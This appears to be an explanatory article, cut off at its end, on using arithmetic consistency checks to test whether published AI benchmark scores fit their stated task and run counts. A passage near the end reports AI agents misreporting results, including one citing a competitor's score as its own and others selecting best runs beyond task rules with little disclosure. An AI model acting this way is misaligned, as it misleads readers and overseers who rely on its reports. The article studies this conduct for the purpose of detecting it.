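An evaluator can either drop a task that won't run or count it as a failure. Dropping it reduces the task count, which may be detectable from the arithmetic. But if the evaluator counts it as a failure, the task count doesn't change, and the score is the same as if the task had run and failed.

When Gemini 3 Pro had repeated connection errors on the old Tier 4, Epoch AI marked three of the 48 problems as incorrect. The model scored 19% (9 out of 48), but would have scored 20% (9 out of 45) if those three problems had been excluded. Grok 4 had errors on eight of the 48 problems and scored 2%, or one problem. Only Epoch AI's notes show how many problems failed for technical reasons.

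Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2 on a random sample of 100 of the 290 private problems in the easier tiers, but scored most other models on all 290. A reader who assumed that every score on those tiers had the same task count would therefore be wrong.

### GPT-5 on 477 of 500 tasks

The best-known exclusion in a launch announcement cannot be detected from the scores. In a footnote to its GPT-5 announcement for developers, OpenAI states that it omitted 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 477, and lists the omitted tasks by name. The table shows how many successes each of the announcement's seven scores would require under four designs.

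| Model | Score | One run, 477 tasks | One run, 500 tasks | Two runs, 477 tasks | Two runs, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | None | None | 715 | 749 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | None | 355 | 677 | 710 |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.7% | 261 | None | 522 | 547 |
| o3 | 69.1% | None | None | 659 | 691 |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 325 | None | 650 | 681 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | None | 273 | 521 | 546 |
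| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.6% | None | 118 | 225 | 236 |

Five of the seven scores don't fit one run on 477 tasks, and four don't fit one run on 500. No other task count up to 500 works either, because GPT-5 nano scored 54.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. The exact scores behind these rounded figures differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a single run on 500 tasks or fewer, each additional success adds at least 0.2 points, so two unequal scores can't be that close. OpenAI must therefore have averaged several runs for at least one of the two models, or scored them on different tasks.

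With two runs per model, all seven scores fit 477 tasks, but they also fit 500. Neither fit is strong evidence, because two runs on 477 tasks (954 attempts) can produce about 95% of all one-decimal percentages, and two runs on 500 can produce all of them. With two runs per model, about 62 of the 250 task counts from 251 to 500 would fit seven arbitrary scores. A reader can therefore find that 477 is possible, but would have no reason to pick it without the footnote.

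If OpenAI had reported a single run of each model, the exclusion would probably have been visible. About half of the possible scores on 477 tasks end in an odd tenth, which is impossible on 500, so all seven scores would have had only about a 1 in 128 chance of fitting 500. Reporting a second decimal would also have helped, because two runs on 500 tasks always give a second decimal of zero, as in 74.90%, whereas 715 successes in 954 attempts give 74.95%.

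Two is the smallest run count that fits this table, but OpenAI may have used more. Its earlier announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, has the same footnote about 23 omitted tasks and gives GPT-4.5 a score of 38.0%. Two runs on 477 tasks can't produce that score, since 362 successes out of 954 round to 37.9% and 363 to 38.1%. Three runs could, as could one run on all 500 tasks. However, the score is doubtful because the announcement's text gives GPT-4.1 a lead of 26.6 points over GPT-4.5, which implies 28.0% for GPT-4.5, so either the text or the table is wrong by ten points.

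OpenAI's GPT-5 table has a similar problem with FrontierMath, and no footnote resolves it. OpenAI lists five scores, 26.3%, 22.1%, 9.6%, 15.8% and 15.4%, without a task count. The easier tiers then had 300 problems, of which 290 were private, and Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 for its own tests of o3. All five scores are possible with five runs each on any of these three sets, but not with one run each, so the scores don't show which problems OpenAI used.

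### Two scores for the same model

Excluded tasks are much easier to count if a developer publishes two scores for the same model, one on the tasks that ran and one on the full benchmark with the missing tasks counted as failures. The number of solved tasks is the same in both, so the two percentages differ only because of their denominators. If F is the size of the full benchmark, the number of tasks that ran is

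n = F × (score on the full set) / (score on the tasks that ran)

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.1 allow the formula to be checked against a known answer. OpenAI reports a score of 54.6% on the tasks that ran, or 52.1% if the 23 others count as zero. The formula gives 500 × 52.1/54.6 = 477.1 tasks that ran, with a range of 476.2 to 478.0 after allowing for rounding in both percentages. The upper limit is slightly above 478, but that count would require the average number of solved tasks to lie between 260.749 and 260.750, so the only realistic answer is 477, which matches the actual count of 500 − 23.

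The same calculation appears to explain two published scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from early 2025. Keenable gives 63.7% and cites Anthropic's release note. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI GPT-4.1*, a much weaker source, gives 62.3% in a comparison with OpenAI's models. Neither gives the number of tasks. If 62.3% is the score on all 500 tasks, the formula gives 489.0 tasks for the 63.7% score, with a range of 488.2 to 489.8. The only whole number in that range is 489, the task count Epoch AI reports for this model.

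Converting each percentage to a number of solved tasks gives nearly the same range:

- 62.3% of 500 tasks: 311.25 up to 311.75
- 63.7% of 489 tasks: 311.25 up to 311.74

The 11 missing tasks therefore added less than half a success per run to the full-set score. If Claude had solved them as often as the rest, they would have added seven. Anthropic apparently counted them as failures, although the arithmetic would be the same if Claude had attempted all 11 and failed nearly every time.

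Neither range contains a whole number, so Anthropic must have averaged at least two runs. Two runs with 623 successes in total, or 311.5 per run, would produce both scores. Averaging did not hide the exclusion here, because the ratio of the two scores doesn't depend on the number of runs.

The percentages also cannot be swapped between the two task counts. Allowing for rounding, a score of 63.7% on 500 tasks would mean the model solved at least 318.25 on average, and 62.3% on 489 would mean it solved fewer than 304.9. The difference is more than 13 tasks, but only 11 are missing from the smaller set.

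Both percentages are probably genuine, given the agreement with Epoch AI's count, but their pairing with 500 and 489 tasks is inferred from secondary sources. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* refers to an appendix for the test setup, where the two scores can be checked before they are cited.

### What the full-set score could have been

Once the number of excluded tasks is known, a reader can put limits on the score for the whole benchmark. Let p be the reported percentage, n the number of tasks scored, e the number excluded, and F = n + e the full size. If the model would have failed every excluded task, its score on the full set is

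p × n/F

If it would have solved all of them, its score is higher by 100 × e/F percentage points. For GPT-5, 74.9% of 477 tasks is about 357.3 solved. Dividing by 500 gives 71.5%, and adding the 23 excluded tasks first gives 380.3 out of 500, or 76.1%. (Since the 74.9% is itself rounded, the lower limit could also be 71.4%.)

| Model | Reported score | Tasks scored | Lowest full-set score | Highest full-set score |
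|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 of 500 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 477 of 500 | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 477 of 500 | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 489 of 500 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% | 41 of 43 | 93.0% | 97.7% |

The distance between the limits depends only on the share of tasks excluded. The reported score is rarely midway between them, and a high score can fall much further than it can rise. GPT-5's score could fall by 3.4 points or rise by 1.2, and Astra's could fall by 4.5 or rise by 0.1.

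These limits matter most when developers score different sets of tasks. Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks, which is 0.4 points below GPT-5's score on 477. GPT-5 would have to solve about 15 of the 23 excluded tasks to match Opus 4.1 on the full benchmark. If it solved them at the same rate as the other 477, it would solve 17 and stay slightly ahead. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether it would.

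GPT-5's lead over o3 is more certain because OpenAI's footnote applies to both models. On the same 477 tasks, GPT-5 solved about 28 more than o3. Even if o3 had solved all 23 excluded tasks and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still have led by almost five tasks, or 0.9 percentage points.

### Why developers left tasks out

OpenAI describes its technical reasons for excluding 23 problems in two ways. In the footnote to its GPT-5 table, it says the problems "could not run on our infrastructure", but elsewhere in the same announcement it says their solutions "did not reliably pass" there. No model can receive credit for a task that can't run at all. But if a correct solution passes only some of the time, a model might have earned credit in some runs, and excluding the task removes those successes along with some undeserved failures.

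OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix problems in the original SWE-bench, including tests that fail for reasons such as the operating system or the Python version. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons. It says that Anthropic fixed the problems for its later releases and that the benchmark's maintainers have repaired many of them for their own leaderboard. The tasks could therefore be run, but only with extra work.

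Runs on the first version of the Bash Only leaderboard together solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excluded, so models can also solve many of the excluded tasks. The lowest full-set score, which assumes that a model fails every excluded task, is therefore probably too low. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16.

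However, the 11 successes don't show that the excluded tasks are as easy as the rest. No single run on that version of the leaderboard can have solved more than those 11, or 69% of the 16. If a model solved 69% of the excluded tasks and at least 75% of the others, the excluded tasks would be somewhat harder for it, and leaving them out would raise its score slightly. Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks may also differ from OpenAI's 23.

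A developer could choose which tasks to leave out after seeing which ones its model failed. OpenAI's list gives some evidence against this for GPT-5, because OpenAI had listed the same 23 tasks in its announcement of GPT-4.1 about four months earlier. The list also allows a better comparison than calculated limits do, because anyone with task-by-task results for another model can remove the same 23 tasks and compute its score on the remaining 477.

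## Scoring rules that break the simple fraction

The calculations so far assume that a grader marks every attempt right or wrong and that all attempts count equally. Many benchmarks use other rules. Some only change the denominator, and the interval test works once the reader finds the new one. Others leave no fixed step between neighbouring scores, so a score that fails the test does not rule out a task or run count.

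### Partial credit and tasks with several parts

If a grader can award half a point on any of 30 tasks, the score moves in steps of 1/60, or 1.67 percentage points. A score of 71.7% is impossible with 30 right-or-wrong answers, but possible with 43 half-points out of 60. Two runs with right-or-wrong grading and 43 successes in 60 attempts would give the same score, so a reader can't tell half-points from a second run by arithmetic alone. If the grader can award any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.73 for a partly correct translation, the score has no fixed step.

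The denominator also depends on how a benchmark scores tasks with several graded parts. Suppose a benchmark has 20 problems with 64 parts in total. If a problem counts only when every part is right, the denominator is 20. If each part earns a point, the denominator is 64, and a model with 45 correct parts scores 70.3%, which would be impossible in a single run of 20 problems scored all-or-nothing.

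Scores based on rubrics, which list the criteria that a good answer should meet, may or may not be simple fractions, depending on how they are averaged. For example, 12 tasks might have rubrics with three to seven criteria each, 60 in total. If the evaluator divides the total number of criteria met by 60, scores move in steps of 1.67 points. If the evaluator instead averages the 12 task percentages, the score combines thirds, quarters, fifths, sixths and sevenths. The common denominator is then 12 × 420 = 5,040, and nearly every one-decimal score is possible. The exceptions are near the ends of the scale. The smallest possible loss is one criterion out of seven on one task, which gives 98.8%, so a reported 99.5% would still not fit.

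### A dispute over composite ratings

The psychologists' dispute over scent ratings depended on this kind of denominator. In *Sexual Chemosignals*, Wisman and Shrira (2020) had men smell sweat samples from women who had been looking at either erotic or neutral material. In all three experiments, the men gave the samples from the erotic condition a higher average score for attractiveness, though in the third the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the first experiment, the attractiveness score was the average of two ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, for pleasantness and sexiness. The other two experiments added a third rating, for attractiveness itself.

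*Getting Serious About the Assessment and Promotion of Replicable Sexual Science* (Sakaluk, 2020) challenged the findings. According to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, the GRIM part of the dispute was whether to divide by the number of men (N) or by 2N or 3N. The table tests the six attractiveness means both ways.

| Experiment | Men (N) | Reported mean | Sum of ratings, one per man | Sum of ratings, two or three per man |
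|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.60 | None | 173 (of 48 ratings) |
| 1 | 24 | 3.33 | 80 | 160 (of 48 ratings) |
| 2 | 32 | 2.44 | 78 | 234 (of 96 ratings) |
| 2 | 32 | 2.18 | None | 209 (of 96 ratings) |
| 3 | 35 | 3.02 | None | 317 (of 105 ratings) |
| 3 | 35 | 2.84 | None | 298 (of 105 ratings) |

Four of the six means are impossible with one rating per man, but all six are possible with two or three. The second result is weak evidence that the means are correct, because almost every two-decimal mean is possible with 96 ratings, and all of them are possible with 105.

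Even 2N and 3N undercount the ratings behind each mean, because each man rated several scents in each condition: 11 in the first experiment, six in the second and seven in the third. Each mean in the first experiment averages 24 × 11 × 2 = 528 ratings, and the means in the second and third average 576 and 735. With that many ratings, every two-decimal mean is possible, so GRIM could not have exposed an error in any of the six means.

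GRIM does apply to questions that each person answered once per condition. The first two experiments report twelve such means, ten for the women's reactions to the films and two for the men's own arousal. All pass the test. For example, the women in the first experiment reported an average arousal of 4.64 after the erotic film, which is 51/11 rounded to two decimals, and the men in the second reported 2.22 after the neutral scents, which is 71/32 rounded the same way.

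The third experiment also has a composite small enough to test. Seven women rated their arousal after each of four stimuli, and Wisman and Shrira report an average of 1.36 for the neutral material. That mean is possible with all 28 ratings, because 38/28 is 1.36, but not with only seven, since 9/7 is 1.29 and 10/7 is 1.43. An arbitrary mean would fit 28 ratings only about 28% of the time, so this fit is stronger evidence than the fits in the table.

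The GRIM objection was only part of the case against the study. In a later response to his critics, Sakaluk wrote that he had applied ten tests of the evidence, and he pointed out how close the three main p-values (.01, .044 and .054) were to the usual threshold of .05. McCarthy, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Broad Agreement, But Notes of Caution*, found that Wisman and Shrira had doubled the apparent size of their effects by using a formula meant for separate groups. The correction weakened Sakaluk's argument that the effects were implausibly large, but McCarthy and colleagues still called the remaining anomalies troubling. Showing that a GRIM objection used the wrong denominator therefore removes that criticism but doesn't settle whether the findings are sound.

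If an evaluator adds up the parts instead of averaging them, the number of parts does not enter the denominator. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* describes a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group, whose self-esteem score was the sum of eight yes-or-no items. Each patient's total is a whole number, so the denominator is 40, not 320. The reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 both fail the GRIM test, because 227/40 is 5.675 and 231/40 is 5.775, which round to 5.68 and 5.78. Both would fit if someone had dropped the third decimal instead of rounding. The journal later retracted the trial article after concerns about its data and p-values.

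In a benchmark report, the equivalent step is to find the smallest unit the grader scored, then check whether the evaluator averaged or summed the scores.

### Missing attempts, pass@k and efficiency

Equal repeated runs only multiply the task count, but a crash or timeout can leave some tasks with fewer attempts than others. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tasks four times and loses one attempt. The model succeeds in 100 of the 116 attempts on the 29 complete tasks and in two of the three on the other. There are three ways to score this:

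- Dividing all successes by all completed attempts gives 102/119, or 85.7%.
- Averaging the success rates of the 30 tasks gives 85.6%. Quarters and thirds have a common denominator of 12, so the score is a fraction of 30 × 12 = 360.
- Counting the lost attempt as a failure gives 102/120, or 85.0%.

Neither of the first two scores fits 120 attempts, which correctly shows that the design was not four equal runs. It doesn't show how many attempts are missing. If the evaluator states that number, the reader can test the first two methods separately, because of the denominators 119 and 360, 85.7% fits only 119 and 85.6% fits only 360.

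The pass@5 results on AISI's expert tasks are one case of pass@k, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. With exactly k attempts per task, the denominator is the task count. But evaluators often make more attempts than k and estimate the chance from all of them. If a model succeeds in c of s attempts at a task, the standard estimate is

1 − C(s − c, k)/C(s, k)

where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of s. The formula gives the chance that k attempts picked at random from the s include at least one success.

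With four attempts per task and k = 2, there are six possible pairs of attempts. A task earns 0 with no successes, 1/2 with one, 5/6 with two, and 1 with three or four. Suppose a model earns full credit on 20 of 30 tasks, 5/6 on four, 1/2 on four, and nothing on two. Its pass@2 is 25.33/30, or 84.4%. No whole number out of 30 tasks or 120 attempts rounds to that score, but 152 out of 180 does, and 180 (30 × 6) is the correct denominator. For n tasks with s attempts each, the denominator is n × C(s, k). Ten attempts with k = 5 give 252 combinations per task, so 30 tasks have a denominator of 7,560, and a one-decimal score can be ruled out only near 0% or 100%. With k = 1, a task with c successes scores c/s, and the ordinary test applies.

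Some scores depend on how efficiently a model solves a task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. In a simplified version with two levels, people need 20 and 15 actions while the model needs 33 and 47. If the score for each level is the human count divided by the model's, the model gets 20/33 and 15/47, for an average of 46.3%, even though it solved both levels. The denominators are the model's own action counts, which change with every attempt, so a score that doesn't fit the number of levels is not evidence of an error. Similarly, a mean age in a psychology paper can fail GRIM if the researchers calculated ages from dates of birth, because the individual ages are then not whole numbers.

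### Averages over unequal categories

Some benchmarks divide their tasks into categories and report the average of the category scores. That average equals the ordinary percentage if the categories are the same size. Otherwise, a task in a small category counts for more than a task in a large one.

In a benchmark with 20 coding tasks and 30 mathematics tasks, a model might solve 15 coding tasks (75.0%) and 16 mathematics tasks (53.3%). Averaging the two percentages gives a score of 64.2%, although the model solved 31 of 50 tasks, or 62.0%. A reader who assumed the score was tasks solved divided by total tasks would find that no single run on 50 or fewer tasks could produce 64.2%. The reader might then conclude that the evaluator had averaged nine runs of 50 tasks, because 289 out of 450 rounds to 64.2% and no smaller number of runs can produce that score if exact halves round up.

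Fazekas and Kovács, in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, handle such averages by looking for whole numbers of successes in each part that would produce the reported score. If a is the number of coding tasks solved and b the number of mathematics tasks, the average is

(a/20 + b/30)/2 = (3a + 2b)/120

For a score of 64.2%, 3a + 2b must be at least 76.98 and less than 77.1, so the sum is 77. Seven combinations give 77, from a = 7 and b = 28 to a = 19 and b = 10. The score is therefore possible under this design, but the number of tasks solved could be anywhere from 29 to 35, or 58% to 70% of the benchmark.

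Looking for combinations of a and b rules out more scores than just using 120 as the denominator. A score of 99.2% would fit 119 out of 120, but no combination makes 3a + 2b equal to 119. The highest possible score below 100% is 98.3%, or 118 out of 120, from missing one mathematics task.

If the evaluator reports the lowest and highest category scores, they narrow the search further. Fazekas and Kovács add these limits as conditions. In the example, if neither category score was below 60%, only one of the seven combinations remains: 13 coding tasks and 19 mathematics tasks.

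For two categories, a reader can try all 21 × 31 = 651 combinations. With many categories, there are too many combinations to try, so Fazekas and Kovács use *integer programming*, a standard method for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions.

The average of the scores on two test sets can also be written as a fraction, with a denominator of twice the least common multiple of the set sizes. For sets of 30 and 50 questions, the denominator is 2 × 150 = 300. A model that answers 24 and 31 questions correctly averages 71.0%, which is 213/300, but no whole number of correct answers out of the combined 80 questions gives 71.0%.

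In OpenAI's GPT-5 table, the scores on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, are averages over the benchmark's standard and vision sets. Each set has 1,730 questions, so the average equals the percentage for all 3,460. Any one-decimal score is possible with that many questions, so readers can't infer from the row what OpenAI ran or left out.

### Testing several scores together

Fazekas and Kovács developed their tests for *binary classifiers*, programs that sort cases into two groups, such as scans with and without a disease. Their software package, described in *mlscorecheck*, needs the reported scores, the possible rounding error, and a description of the experiment, including the number of cases in each group. By default it allows an error of one unit in the last printed digit, which covers truncation as well as rounding.

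For results from a single test set, the package looks for a possible *confusion matrix*, the table of correct and incorrect decisions for the positive and negative cases. Once the size of each group is known, the numbers of correctly classified positive and negative cases determine the rest of the table. The package tries every possible value of one number and calculates which values of the other would produce each reported score. If no pair of whole numbers produces all the scores, the scores are inconsistent with the experiment as described.

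Checking related figures together can reveal errors that GRIM would miss. For example, a paper might test a program on 40 scans with a disease and 60 without, and report that it correctly classified 90.0% of the first group and 80.0% of the second, with an overall accuracy of 85.0%. Each figure is possible on its own, as 36/40, 48/60 and 85/100. But 36 and 48 correct decisions add up to 84, so the overall accuracy must be 84.0%.

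This contradiction persists with large test sets. With 40,000 and 60,000 scans, the overall accuracy would still have to be within about 0.05 points of 84%. A benchmark report that gives category scores, category sizes and an overall percentage can therefore be checked for consistency even above 1,000 attempts, where any single one-decimal score matches some whole number of successes.

Machine-learning researchers often test a classifier by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into several parts, called folds, test on each in turn after training on the rest, and average the results. Averaging over folds poses the same problem as averaging over categories, but integer programming works for only four of the 20 scores the package can test on a single test set: accuracy, the success rate in each of the two groups, and the average of those two rates. It doesn't work for the others because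 they are not simple sums of the success counts. If a paper doesn't say whether it averages the folds' scores or pools their counts, the user has to test both possibilities.

Fazekas and Kovács stress that their tests, unlike statistical ones, have no false-positive rate. The program reports a misfit only when no possible result of the assumed experiment matches the reported scores, so a misfit proves that either the scores or the assumptions about the experiment are wrong. It does not prove which, because the same scores may be possible with a different number of cases or another way of averaging.

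### Eye scans and other applications

The largest application was to programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph shows the retina as a disc, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers scored only the disc and others the whole rectangle, often without saying which. Classifying the dark pixels as "not a vessel" is easy, so including them raises the score. If a program gets 630 of the 700 pixels in the disc right, its accuracy is 90%. Adding 300 dark pixels, all classified correctly, raises it to 93%.

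Kovács and Fazekas tested the scores in more than 100 papers against both possibilities. About 30% of the scores fit neither, and each of the rest fit only one. They could therefore tell which pixels many of the researchers had used, and found that papers had ranked programs by scores that were not comparable. They also worked out a correction that makes the scores comparable, and used it to produce a new ranking. According to *mlscorecheck*, such flaws affect more than 100 papers, while according to one passage in the 2023 paper on the method, the problem affects "the majority of studies".

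Scores that don't fit the stated test data can also expose an undisclosed change to that data. Several studies claimed almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a data set with 38 premature births and 262 others. One study reported an accuracy of 94.47% with five-fold cross-validation. There are 918 ways to distribute the cases among five folds, and Fazekas and Kovács found that none could produce the study's scores. The study had used artificial examples to raise the number of premature births to 244, but did not make clear whether these were only for training. The scores become possible if the test data also included artificial examples.

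That second finding is weaker than the first because 244 premature births can be divided into folds in about 2.6 million ways, so it isn't surprising that one of them fits. An earlier team provided better support when it rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and concluded that artificial examples in the test data were the most likely cause of the high scores.

Fazekas and Kovács also looked at ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, three had a few that might be typing errors, and two had scores that did not match the described experiments. In one of those last two, the arithmetic was correct under the unusual weighting the paper used, but Fazekas and Kovács still counted the scores as inconsistent with the usual definitions.

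The package has since extended the method beyond binary classifiers. It has ten test functions for binary classification, six for classification into more than two groups and one for numerical predictions. It also includes descriptions of experiments on ten public medical data sets, seven of them retinal, so a user can test a paper that used one of these by entering only the paper's scores. Its developers planned to add repeated hold-out validation, in which researchers split the data at random several times and average the results.

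## What a misfit shows and how to report it

A misfit shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake, which may be the reader's own. It has eight possible explanations. A reader should start with the easiest to rule out and leave any accusation until last.

### Eight explanations, in the order to test them

1. *Transcription error.* Someone, perhaps the reader, copied a digit wrongly. Look for the same score in the developer's other tables, charts and text, or for a stated gap between two models that implies a different score. If every copy agrees, go on.
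2. *Rounding or a copied figure.* Repeat the test with the other rounding rules and with one decimal fewer. Dropping a decimal makes almost any score fit, so this explanation also needs a sign of copying, such as a column of final zeros. Without one, the digits are probably genuine and the denominator is in doubt.
3. *A different version of the benchmark.* Compare the date of the score with the benchmark's release history, and test the size of each version. Under its GPT-5 table, OpenAI notes that the scores on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions) differ slightly from those in an earlier post, which came from a former version. If no version available at the time fits, look at the scoring.
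4. *Scoring rule.* Find out how the grader turns answers into a score. Two benchmarks in the GPT-5 table have no fixed step: OpenAI-MRCR, which measures how closely the model's text matches the correct answer, and SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI reports as a sum of money earned on freelance coding tasks. The test doesn't apply to such scores. If the grader marks every attempt right or wrong and all attempts count equally, consider repeated runs.
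5. *Averaging over runs.* Test all the developer's scores on two, three or more runs of the full benchmark. If two models' scores differ by less than one task is worth, they can't both come from single runs over the same tasks. But if one smaller task count fits every score in a single run, excluded tasks are the better explanation.
6. *Excluded tasks.* Look for a footnote or a list of omissions that confirms the smaller count. A developer can also exclude tasks and average over runs, as OpenAI evidently did for GPT-5. If no plausible combination of tasks and runs fits, ask the developer for the number of successes.
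7. *Reporting error.* The developer calculated the score wrongly or misdescribed the test. This kind of mistake appears in every copy of the score, because it happened before publication. Task-by-task results reveal it, either because they give a different score or because they cover a different number of tasks or runs than the developer stated.
8. *False figure.* Someone knowingly published a score that the test did not produce. Arithmetic can't distinguish this from a reporting error. Only records can, such as logs or messages showing that the developer knew the real result.

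Averaging and exclusions probably cause more misfits than typing errors do, but they come later in this order because they can explain too much. With enough runs, any percentage is possible, so a reader who tried averaging first would never need to look further.

### What psychologists found in the data

Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the 36 articles with apparently impossible means, choosing those with the more serious problems. They received eight data sets and, from a ninth author, enough information to check the means. All nine articles contained reporting errors, and eight contained errors of the kind that GRIM detects.

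In six of the nine, the reported sample size was at least part of the problem. One author had left several participants out of the analysis but still counted them in the article. Another article reported five too few exclusions from one group. A third spelled out the wrong total as the first word of its methods section, so a simple typing slip is hard to imagine. In other cases, some participants had not answered every question, so the means in the same table were based on different numbers of people.

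Other errors came from calculation or copying. In one article, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells and included the first group's mean and standard deviation as if they were data from the second group. In another, a table contained the wrong numbers, copied from the statistics program. Rounding caused incorrect means in only one data set. Two articles needed extensive corrections, and Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting one of them.

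Brown and Heathers were also wrong about one article. They took a score to be for a single question when it was a composite of several, and the article had reported it correctly.

They describe none of the nine articles as fabricated, but this doesn't show that fabrication is rare, because an author who had invented data would have had good reason not to share them. Of the other 12 authors, five refused to share their data, two never replied, four agreed but did not deliver, and one was unreachable.

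AI developers can make the same kinds of mistake as psychology researchers, but probably not at the same rates. A task that fails to run is like a participant who drops out, and a developer can easily describe the test it planned instead of the one it scored. However, developers normally calculate scores with software, which leaves less room for typing errors, and they often average over repeated runs, which most psychology studies do not. We therefore can't use the six cases out of nine to estimate how often a developer's misfit comes from its task count.

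Developers may also be harder to question than journal authors. Authors in two of the three journals had agreed in writing to share data for verification, yet 12 of the 21 data requests across all three journals failed. A reader who wants task-by-task results from an AI company usually has no such agreement to cite.

### Unstated practices and flattering ones

If a misfit leads a reader to an average or an exclusion that the developer didn't mention, the reader can report that omission. Claiming that the average or exclusion raised the score requires separate evidence.

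Suppose a model attempts a 30-task test five times and solves 23, 24, 24, 25 and 27 tasks. The average is 123 successes out of 150, or 82.0%, which is impossible for a single run. If the developer publishes only the best run, the score is 90.0%, which fits a single run. The check therefore flags the average and passes the best score, even though the average is a more reliable measure of the model's performance.

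If a developer fixes the number of runs in advance, averaging them reduces the influence of luck without raising the expected score. The developer should still state the run count, but omitting it is not by itself a reason to think the score is too high.

Excluding tasks can raise or lower a score. The figures in OpenAI's *GPT‑4.1* announcement show that leaving out 23 tasks of SWE-bench Verified added at most about 2.5 points to that model's score. Technical problems can be a genuine reason to exclude tasks. Epoch AI, which has no models of its own to promote, also drops tasks for this reason.

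To show intent, a critic would need evidence of how the developer made the choice. It would be suspicious if a developer picked the tasks after seeing which ones its new model failed, or stopped adding runs when the average looked good. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, all of OpenAI's SWE-bench runs use the same fixed subset of 477 tasks. A fixed subset can't be adjusted to suit each new model, although it could have favoured whichever model OpenAI was testing when it drew up the list.

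### Errors that pass the check

A score can be possible and still be wrong, because the check can't detect a real result reported in the wrong place. This may be a common mistake in papers written by AI agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared 211 results from a sample of such papers with the files from the agents' experiments. They found 53 results without proper support, of which 47 were values from a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported results were misplaced values. One agent had reported the score of the method it was trying to beat as its own method's score.

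These figures come from one benchmark with nine agents, and both people who labelled the results belonged to the research team. They don't show how often developers make the same mistake in system cards. But they do show that a number can be possible, and even appear in the records, without supporting the reported result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that only searching the files for a matching value would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported results.

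The same thing could happen in a benchmark table. If OpenAI had printed GPT-5 mini's 71.6% on Aider polyglot in the column for o3, the score would still fit the benchmark's 225 exercises, because it is a real score on those exercises. The check would be more likely to catch a score from another benchmark. For example, GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified would be impossible in the Aider row, where 168 successes give 74.7% and 169 give 75.1%. But about 23% of arbitrary scores would fit 225 exercises by chance.

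The check can sometimes catch a misstated run count. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a paper that reported ten runs when the agent had made only nine. If an agent succeeded 200 times in total over nine runs of 30 tasks, its score would be 74.1%. Ten runs could not produce that score, because 222 successes out of 300 give 74.0% and 223 give 74.3%.

Selecting the best of several runs can't be detected from the reported percentage if each run covers the same tasks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount an Epoch AI study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. When Epoch AI removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. A reader could discover the selection from the agents' logs but not from their scores.

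Developers can also make the check useless without meaning to. If OpenAI had reported GPT-5's score as 75%, that figure would have matched any count from 356 to 360 successes in one run on 477 tasks, or from 373 to 377 on 500, and nobody would have had a reason to ask about repeated runs. Anthropic's averages over 25 or 50 trials of SWE-bench Verified cover too many attempts for the check to work. Unlabelled charts and undisclosed differences in run counts between models also weaken the check.

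A developer who wanted to deceive readers could easily avoid a misfit. On 500 tasks, adding five imaginary successes turns 74.8% into 75.8%, and both scores are possible. Brown and Heathers introduce GRIM with an invented psychology example of a less careful deception. In it, a researcher adds 0.40 to one group's true mean of 4.79 and lowers the other group's mean by the same amount to make the difference statistically significant. The resulting mean of 5.19 is impossible, but 5.18 would have passed the test. A typing error could also have produced 5.19.

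The check is therefore better at finding carelessness and missing information than at finding fraud. It also puts developers who report more decimals at a disadvantage, because only their scores are precise enough to fail. A reader shouldn't trust a rounded score more just because it can't be tested.

### A model write-up

A write-up should state the assumptions its finding depends on. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* recommends calling a mean inconsistent "if the variable was integer-scored and N is correct", and warns that one failed test does not prove fabrication. For a benchmark score, the equivalent assumptions are the task count, the run count, right-or-wrong grading and the rounding rule.

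It is also worth asking the developer about a misfit before publishing, because it may have an innocent explanation. Brown and Heathers did not name the articles they had flagged, partly for that reason, but a critic of a well-known model can't offer the same anonymity.

A narrow question may work better than a request for all the data. One of the psychologists said that sharing the data would be difficult because they were part of a much larger study. Brown and Heathers then described the specific inconsistencies, and the psychologist checked them and confirmed that the reported sample size was wrong. An AI developer could likewise answer a question about one score by giving two numbers.

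GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified could be written up like this:

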